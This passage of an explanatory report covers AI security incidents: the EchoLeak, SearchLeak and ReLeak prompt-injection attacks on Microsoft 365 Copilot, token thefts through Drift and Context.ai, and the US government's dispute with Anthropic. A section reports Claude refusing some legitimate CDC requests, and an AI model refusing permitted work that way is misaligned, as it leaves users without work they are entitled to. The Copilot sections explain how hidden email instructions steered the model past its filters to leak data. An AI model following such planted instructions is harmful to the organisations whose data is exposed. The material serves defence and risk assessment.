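These are reasons to design the evaluator carefully, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Two evaluators answering to different political authorities would at least miss different problems, and a company would find it harder to please both in secret. Congress could also start with a smaller step than a new agency, by requiring xAI and other suppliers to keep a tamper-proof record of every change to the instructions their models follow in government, and giving its own auditors the right to read it. This record would cover the one kind of tampering that has demonstrably changed a major model's answers, though it would not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

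## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A model can expose an institution's data even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights. In June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An attacker could have stolen a company's internal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything.

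The attack relied on prompt injection, already a familiar problem. The software developer Simon Willison had seen similar data leaks in a dozen products. EchoLeak attracted more attention because Copilot was widely used and the victim did not have to make a mistake.

### What Copilot could read

Like the invented hospital's assistant, Copilot uses a search program to find material for its answers. It could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to Aim's own report on the flaw, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

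This access makes Copilot worth paying for. Suppose a manager wants to know what the company agreed with a supplier, and the answer is spread across the supplier's email, a spreadsheet and a chat between colleagues. Copilot can combine them in seconds, but to do so it has to process text written by an outsider alongside the company's confidential figures.

Only employees can use Copilot, and it searches with the permissions of the person asking, so a junior employee cannot use it to read the chief executive's mail. However, an outsider can still write to someone who has access to valuable files.

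### From an outside email to a leak

At each step of the attack, some part of the system gave the outsider's text more trust than it deserved.

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The mail system delivered the message, as it does with most mail from strangers.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The search program selected the attacker's email as relevant and put it in the model's input along with internal material.
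3. The model treated part of the email as instructions and picked out confidential information from the rest of its input.
4. When the employee's software displayed the answer, it automatically sent that information to the attacker's server.

Aim calls this a "scope violation", because text from outside the company gained the use of information from inside it.

Security researchers call such an attack *zero-click*, but the employee still had to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss as saying that Copilot scanned emails in the background, which suggests that receiving one was enough. In Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieved the email in response to a question. If that is right, employees who used Copilot most were most at risk.

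It is also easy to overstate how much an attacker could have stolen. Ravia says the attack could leak whatever was in the model's input at the time, meaning the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for it and some details loaded in advance. A single answer would therefore have exposed only some of the documents Copilot could access. Repeated leaks could have added up to a great deal, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the vulnerable data could include everything Copilot had access to.

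Microsoft had tried to prevent this kind of attack by giving Copilot a filter for suspicious instructions and restricting what its answers could link to or load, but the researchers got past all of these defenses. Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to stop the attack.

### A severity score of 9.3

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores appear in the flaw's public record at GCVE (2025), and both come from a standard formula that adds a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a number for the damage it could do. If the flaw lets an attacker reach beyond the component that contains it, the formula also multiplies the total by 1.08:

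Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft and the database both rated the flaw as easy to exploit and said the loss of confidentiality could be high. Only Microsoft judged that the attack crossed a security boundary and could alter some information. Microsoft's judgement seems better, since the flaw was in Copilot but the stolen data could come from mail and files.

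The score does not measure whether anyone has used the flaw. Microsoft told Goldman that the problem had been fixed before it affected any customers. Gruss said there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers, and the US cyber-security agency CISA recorded no exploitation in June 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a live product, not that criminals used it.

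These statements are reassuring but hard for outsiders to check. A victim would probably have seen no sign of theft, and the attack could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source. Microsoft has the best records for finding a past attack, but it is also the party that announcing one would hurt most.

### One repair for every customer

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair before the public announcement on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was at the very high end for such a repair, partly because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

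Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so once the fix was ready, Microsoft could protect every customer at once, including those with no security staff, without anyone installing an update. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. If each had needed to install an update, some would have taken months, and a few would probably never have done it. Hospitals that run their own models with Ollama must install updates themselves, so they face this risk of late or missed fixes.

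The same arrangement had exposed all those customers at once. In the months before the repair, an attacker who discovered the method could have tried it on any of them. Customers could not repair Copilot themselves, and they did not know to consider switching it off, because Aim and Microsoft kept the flaw secret. Secrecy was sensible, since an early announcement would have helped attackers more than customers, but it left a hospital using Copilot entirely dependent on how quickly Microsoft worked.

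A small clinic is probably still better off with a supplier that takes five months to fix a flaw than with a server that nobody updates. A large bank with a good security team has more reason to want control over fixes.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used, but researchers soon found others. In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot's search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot then follows the attacker's instructions, searches the victim's data and sends the results out.

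The attacker could reach emails, calendar entries and company files. Emails often contain single-use login codes and password reset links, so the attacker might have used one leak to get into other systems. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web, and fixed it on its servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports that attackers had exploited the flaw.

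Varonis had already found a related technique in the personal version of Copilot. Its researchers were surprised that it also worked in the enterprise version, which was supposed to have stronger protections. In August, Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, that also let an attacker tamper with the assistant's saved memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft had fixed this flaw too.

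On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. These attacks made it much harder to argue that SearchLeak was a less serious problem than EchoLeak because it required a click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the new attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, an email stayed in the inbox until the user asked Copilot for something.

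| Flaw | Made public | What the user had to do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Ask Copilot a question | Complete before disclosure |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Click a link | Complete by disclosure |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

The repair dates for ReLeak come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which also reports that Cato knew of no attacks on real victims. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the conclusion of Cato's researchers that "too little progress has been made".

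Cato and Varonis sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when customers worry about them, but Microsoft acknowledged the flaws and fixed them. The growing list of flaws shows that Microsoft closed particular routes of attack without removing the underlying weakness. It does not prove that Copilot is becoming less secure, because more researchers may be looking for flaws.

### Why prompt injection persists

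As David C explained, a language model has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Willison (2025) and Gruss both blame EchoLeak on this.

Ignoring instructions in documents would not work, because many useful tasks depend on understanding them. An employee may ask Copilot to list the requests in a customer's email, or to fill in a form by following the instructions on it. A filter that blocked every email containing a request would block much of a company's ordinary business mail.

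Filters can look for more specific signs of an attack but will miss some attacks. Ravia notes that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training filters, and that attackers can vary the subject, tone and language almost without limit. Microsoft (2025) calls prompt injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models and describes reliable detection as an open research problem.

Several imperfect filters together can look much stronger than they are. If three filters each missed one attack in 20, and their mistakes were unrelated, the share of attacks that got past all three would be

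0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000

This calculation works for an attacker who sends everyone the same crude message, but a patient attacker studies the filters and looks for a message that passes them all. Aim's researchers spent about three months analyzing Copilot, an effort well within the means of a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

No model in CAISI's public hijacking contest withstood every attack, so an institution cannot rely on model choice alone for protection, though better models may follow fewer hostile instructions.

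### What each defence costs

Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three is vulnerable to data theft. Removing any one of them should prevent this, but customers want all three.

| Defence | Example | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Less access | Stop Copilot from summarising files labelled confidential | It cannot help with some of the most important work |
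| Separating untrusted material | Mark outside text and tell the model not to obey it | The markings can make the model worse at its task |
| Blocking outward channels | Prevent answers from loading material from outside sites | Users lose some genuine links, images and connections |
| Human approval | Let Copilot draft an email but make the user send it | Work takes longer, and users may approve without reading |

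Limiting what Copilot can access reduces the damage from an attack, whatever the method. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and restrict what Copilot does with them, but this works only if the files are labelled correctly. Reddy and Gujral suggest a stricter rule: the assistant would use only internal sources unless the user asked for outside ones. They argue that this design would have stopped EchoLeak. The rule would suit an assistant that answers questions about holiday policy, but a sales team that works mostly with outside email would have to override it routinely.

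Marking outside text is less burdensome but gives weaker protection. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, can put markers around the text, insert a symbol between its words or encode it. The prompt also tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. The markings make the source clearer to the model, but it may still follow those instructions. Microsoft therefore classes Spotlighting as a *probabilistic* defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

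Where possible, Microsoft prefers *deterministic* defences, which are fixed rules in ordinary software that hold even if an attacker fools the model. One approach, information-flow control, tracks where each piece of text came from and prevents untrusted text from influencing important decisions. It is probably the most promising approach because it restores some of the separation that the model lacks. But it also prevents the assistant from doing tasks in which an outsider's request should lead to an action.

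Outward channels can also be blocked with deterministic rules. Reddy and Gujral list which defences should stop each step of EchoLeak in a table, where strict limits on outside connections would prevent the final leak but separating the text alone would not. A note to the table refers to "our tests", but they acknowledge elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table is better read as a reasoned argument than as evidence.

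Fixed rules can also have gaps. Copilot already restricted outside connections when Aim found EchoLeak, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed in one of the ReLeak attacks. Every new feature that can load an image, open a file or run a program may create another way for data to leak, and Microsoft has to find every one before an attacker does.

Human approval works best for visible actions. If Copilot proposes an email to an unknown address, an attentive employee may refuse to send it. In EchoLeak, nobody would have seen a request to approve, because displaying the answer was enough to send the data. Requiring approval every time Copilot read an outside email would have covered this case, but few people would have kept using Copilot that way for long.

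Microsoft's guidance for companies that build AI systems, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, recommends using several of these defences together. It warns that they add complexity, can slow the system down and will sometimes block legitimate work. It also advises designers to expect some attacks to succeed. An institution that accepts this advice should let an assistant read only information whose exposure the institution could tolerate.

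### The same weakness in a hospital

Imagine that the 300-bed hospital gives its doctors an assistant that reads both email and patient records. An attacker writes to 400 members of staff. If one in 20 later asks a question that brings up the attacker's email, and each answer draws on the records of three patients, the attacker could obtain information about

400 × 0.05 × 3 = 60 patients

The hospital might not know whose information had leaked unless it had logged which records the assistant retrieved for each answer.

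A hospital also has to worry about false answers, which are a risk to integrity. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's possible damage to integrity as low, and the National Vulnerability Database rated it as none. Those ratings are reasonable for an assistant that summarises meetings. In a hospital, however, an attacker who could steer the assistant might make it leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and blocking outgoing data would not prevent that.

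The hospital could split the work between two assistants. One would read incoming mail and have access only to the appointment calendar. The other would read patient records but no outside mail. A clerk would have to pass information between them, which would use some of the time the hospital had hoped to save.

Even this separation would be incomplete, because patient records contain a lot of text from outside the hospital, such as referral letters, patients' messages and the forms they fill in. The second assistant would still read this text alongside confidential data. The hospital could mark those documents as untrusted and block the assistant's internet access, but doctors would still need to check allergies and doses in the original record.

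## The theft of customer data through the Drift sales assistant

There are no reports of companies losing data through EchoLeak, but in August 2025, two months after its disclosure, thieves stole data from many companies through another AI product, Drift. Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find new customers. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, bought it in 2024. The thieves used access tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy records from Salesloft customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep track of their customers, sales and support requests. They did not need Drift's model to do this, though prompt injection might have given them some of the same data.

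### What an access token allows

Companies connect Drift to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens. An administrator clicks "Connect Account" in Drift's settings, logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection, according to the instructions in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Salesforce then issues a token, a long string of characters that Drift sends with every request. Salesforce fulfils the request if the token is valid and its permissions cover what Drift is requesting.

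A thief with the token doesn't need the administrator's password or the phone code that many logins also require, as Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains. Many access tokens expire quickly, but the thieves also took *refresh tokens*, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

Drift has to work even when no employee is there to log in, so Salesloft kept its customers' tokens on its own cloud servers. Because each customer had handed over access to one account, Salesloft had access to hundreds. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

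Salesforce's defences did not help because the requests carried valid tokens and looked like Drift's normal work. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) reports that the security company Darktrace noticed something odd at two of its customers. At one of them, the thieves logged in, requested the data and deleted a record of the job within a minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set the software to wait for a person's approval. Darktrace sells this software, so it has an interest in telling the story, but the example shows how little time a human reviewer would have had.

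### How the thieves got in

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders use Salesloft's account at GitHub, a site where programmers store code |
| 8 to 18 August | They copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They read email in a few Google accounts connected to Drift |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning about the thefts |
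| 28 August | Google warns that Drift's other connections are also at risk |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. Mandiant found that the intruders had downloaded code from the GitHub account and added a guest user. They later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. In early September, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* criticised Salesloft for not explaining how the intruders had managed either step.

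According to Mandiant's final summary, the intruders used access tokens for GitHub and copied secrets that Salesloft had stored there or nearby. Those secrets may have given them access to the Amazon environment, but the summary does not say so or explain how they obtained the GitHub tokens. It dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so suspicious activity continued for about two weeks after the Salesforce tokens stopped working.

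Salesloft first told customers, wrongly, that they were safe if they had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's account of the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), added that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift Email. It told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. By then, customers who had relied on Salesloft's first notice had lost about a week in which they could have cancelled their non-Salesforce tokens.

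### What the victims lost

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That number includes Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, where the attempted theft failed. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the attacks had involved them, including more than 20 that sold cyber-security products. Some of the other organisations may have lost nothing, and some may not have disclosed their involvement.

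Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and network services for websites, published the most detailed account. An intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and learning how much data could be exported at once. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare noticed nothing until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August. It then reconstructed the events from the remaining logs.

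Support cases are valuable to thieves because people asking for help sometimes paste in passwords. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Zscaler, a security company, lost customers' names, business email addresses, phone numbers and licence details, along with the text of some support cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes a similar loss of business contacts, sales records and basic case data.

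Google thinks the thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys that would get them into other systems. As of late August, Mandiant had not seen them use any. But on 9 August, three days before the intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, someone using the same internet address tested a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, which no longer worked. Cloudflare suspects the token may have come from another Drift customer, in which case the thieves were already trying out what they had stolen.

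### Whether AI made the theft worse

Mandiant reported no tampering with Drift's model. The fault lay in Salesloft's accounts and connections, and thieves could have taken data in the same way through any program that held tokens for many customers. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes similar thefts, in which criminals tricked Salesforce users into authorising a malicious version of Data Loader, an ordinary tool for moving records in bulk. They also stole tokens or similar secrets from Gainsight and Klue, two other suppliers of business software. SC Media attributes the Drift theft to the same group, ShinyHunters, although in August 2025 Google had found no convincing link between the Drift thieves and other groups.

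AI could still make such thefts more damaging if assistants receive wider and longer-lasting access than other programs, and there is good reason to expect that they will. A contact form only needs to add a new name to a database, while an assistant that answers questions about an order has to read the order. An agent meant to help with any office task has no obvious limit on the access it might need.

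Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, but Drift's token could list every kind of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and export the text of its support cases. That seems to have been more access than the job required. Drift Email's tokens were much narrower and gave access only to the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected.

Drift's tokens could also stay active after a company stopped using it. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July but left its token active because it planned to retire the token by the end of August. The same can happen with any connected program, however, and none of the investigations compares AI tools with other software. They show that Drift had broad access at some companies, but not that it had more access because it used AI.

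### Context.ai and Vercel

A 2026 breach supports the claim about AI more strongly. Context.ai sold an AI office suite whose agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and software, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer, so this was probably shadow AI, though Vercel's Google settings allowed the employee to grant the permissions.

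Trend Micro reports that malware infected Context.ai in about February. Context.ai stopped an intruder in its Amazon environment in March, but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. These systems held settings for customers' software, including some keys and passwords that customers had not marked as sensitive.

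The broad access that made the agents useful also increased the size of the loss. A tool that could only make slides would have needed access to much less of the employee's account. The two companies agree on the route of the attack, which makes their description fairly reliable even though each has reason to draw attention to the other's mistakes.

As far as anyone knows, the Context.ai breach reached fewer organisations than the Drift breach. Vercel says the stolen access may have affected Context.ai's hundreds of users across many organisations, and it confirmed losses for a limited group of its own customers. But the attackers used one employee's token to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which runs other companies' software, while the thieves in the Drift breach got no further than Salesforce at Cloudflare.

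A fault in shared code can expose far more organisations. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. Someone had inserted malicious code into the library. Mercor said it was one of thousands of organisations affected, teiss reports. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, but the company had not confirmed this when The Record asked.

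Such breaches have continued. In June 2026 at least five cyber-security companies confirmed that the Klue theft had affected them, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026). In November *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported breaches at three more suppliers and described thieves who collect AI access tokens to run models at someone else's expense.

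### What a small organisation can manage

A security questionnaire would not have caught the problem at Salesloft. Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, said that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. A small clinic can't inspect a supplier's servers either, but it can limit what it shares with the supplier.

The easiest step is to list every outside program connected to the clinic's mail and records, who uses it and what it can read. The list should include tools that individual employees have connected. Someone then has to cancel the connections that nobody needs. Secureworks, a security company owned by Sophos, removed Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the theft. Zscaler knew about its unused token but lost data because it waited to cancel it. An administrator can usually stop staff from authorising new connections by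 themselves.

The clinic can also refuse a connection. Sophos (2025) used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Without a connection, staff would probably have to copy some data by hand. Narrowing a connection is harder if the product requires broad permissions, and a clinic has little power to make the supplier change them.

Short-lived tokens help less than one might expect. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. Its intruder waited about 4.5 days between first entering Salesforce and copying the support cases, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had the following chance of interrupting the attack:

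4.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 64%

An intruder who started copying at once would almost always have finished before the token was replaced. An intruder still inside Drift's systems could also have stolen the new token. Replacing a dozen tokens by hand every week is unrealistic for a clinic, so it depends on suppliers to replace them automatically.

Okta stopped the thieves by accepting requests only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says this took significant effort, including a private network for all its staff, and that many services do not offer the option. Restricting a single supplier's token is easier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* points out that Salesloft and Gainsight had both published, before the attacks, the addresses they used. Salesforce lets customers restrict access to those addresses. A clinic with a part-time technician could restrict its most important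 connection this way.

Okta also recommends DPoP, a method that ties a token to the program that requested it, so that a copied token does not work elsewhere. Okta sells products that support DPoP. Only the suppliers at each end of a connection can introduce it. An intruder who controls the supplier's servers might still get around either defence by sending requests from an approved address or stealing the key that DPoP relies on.

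Finally, staff can keep passwords and patients' details out of support requests. The owners of the 104 tokens found in Cloudflare's stolen files had given the tokens to Cloudflare, and some owners may never have heard of Drift.

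## When a government must remove a model or loses access to it

A model that staff and contractors have built into their work is much harder to remove than a website assistant such as Drift, which a company that stops trusting it can replace with a contact form after cancelling its access tokens. In early 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to remove Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon had recorded no security concern about the company before their dispute. In June another government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from every customer for almost three weeks.

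### How the Pentagon used Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

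The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it helped authorise Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work.

Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude through its training, through safeguards that can interrupt a harmful conversation, and through a usage policy. Claude Gov had looser limits. Its monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and its policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

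The commercial safeguards did once interfere with an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies dangerous diseases, was using the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Nobody had acted in bad faith, but the agency and its supplier had different ideas of which questions were harmful. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem.

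### Two limits and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

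The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, the Pentagon was right to reject the idea, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to respond.

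Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

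On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

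Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### What the designation requires

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

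| | Section 3252 (defence procurement law) | Section 4713 (supply-chain security law of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
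| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The label bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as the news site MeriTalk reported in April. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the whole department 180 days, or until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks. The ban also had to be added to all current and future contracts.

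Hegseth's announcement had gone much further. It would have stopped, for example, a company that makes army boots from using Claude for payroll. The government later conceded that no law allowed this. Even so, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Dropping them entirely may be simpler for a company whose military and civilian teams share the same software.

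Contractors also had to work out what counted as removal. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Claude's help. A contractor can quickly delete a chat assistant, but the code that Claude has already written for its products is still in them.

### How agencies removed Claude

Civilian agencies acted first. On the day of Trump's order, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, USAi. Treasury staff lost access by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its version of Claude until further notice.

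After the order came, some agencies still had to find out what they depended on. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Those teams could not continue that work until they had another way to do it.

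At least one contractor was able to switch to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

On 26 March Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force, but it is unclear how far the Pentagon went in removing Claude. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the appeal, reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing the model. But government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency,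 part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

There seems to be no public record of how many systems the Pentagon changed, how many exemptions it granted or how much it spent. The only large figures come from Anthropic, which predicted that the full set of measures would make it lose 50–100% of its revenue from Pentagon-related customers and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an interest in showing serious harm, and its forecast does not include what its customers would spend on replacements.

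The civilian ban did not last. By late October GSA had negotiated a discount on Claude, and the health department had given Anthropic a contract without competitive bidding, according to Wilkinson. Offices that moved their work to another model in March and then returned to Claude would have incurred switching costs twice.

### The California ruling

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which went unanswered, that it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down after handing the finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The weights do not change during use. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it for real work.

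The government's lawyers then changed their argument, saying the real danger was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude. Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Pentagon had lost trust in it, which officials had tied to the company's public criticism. Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand.

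The timing supported her conclusion. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". An official who feared sabotage is unlikely to have been so keen to sign. Michael had also written the risk assessment, although under Pentagon rules that job belongs to the under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin found no sign that the department had seriously considered milder measures.

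Her reasoning is strongest on the supposed off switch. It is weaker on new versions, because a model with a secret loyalty could pass the Pentagon's tests. But every supplier's next model carries that risk, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to do.

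### The appeals court ruling

The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. In April they refused to suspend the designation because they thought the military's need to choose its AI during an active conflict outweighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, Anthropic. In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation.

Their argument depends on the meaning of two words in the 2018 law. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), to "manipulate" a product is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns the company's actions, not its motives.

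One argument is that Anthropic would keep its influence through future versions of Claude, even though it could not alter or switch off a model the Pentagon was already using. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and the Pentagon cannot rely for ever on models that are never updated.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. They held that any failure to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic later sent a response and Hegseth still refused to change his decision. They also found that Hegseth was entitled to exclude the company completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

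Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something subversive and deceptive, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not intend to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

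The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252, since the 2018 law is broader. The Pentagon had made a similar point, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts disagreed about more than the wording of the two laws. Judge Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court found that it acted because of the contract.

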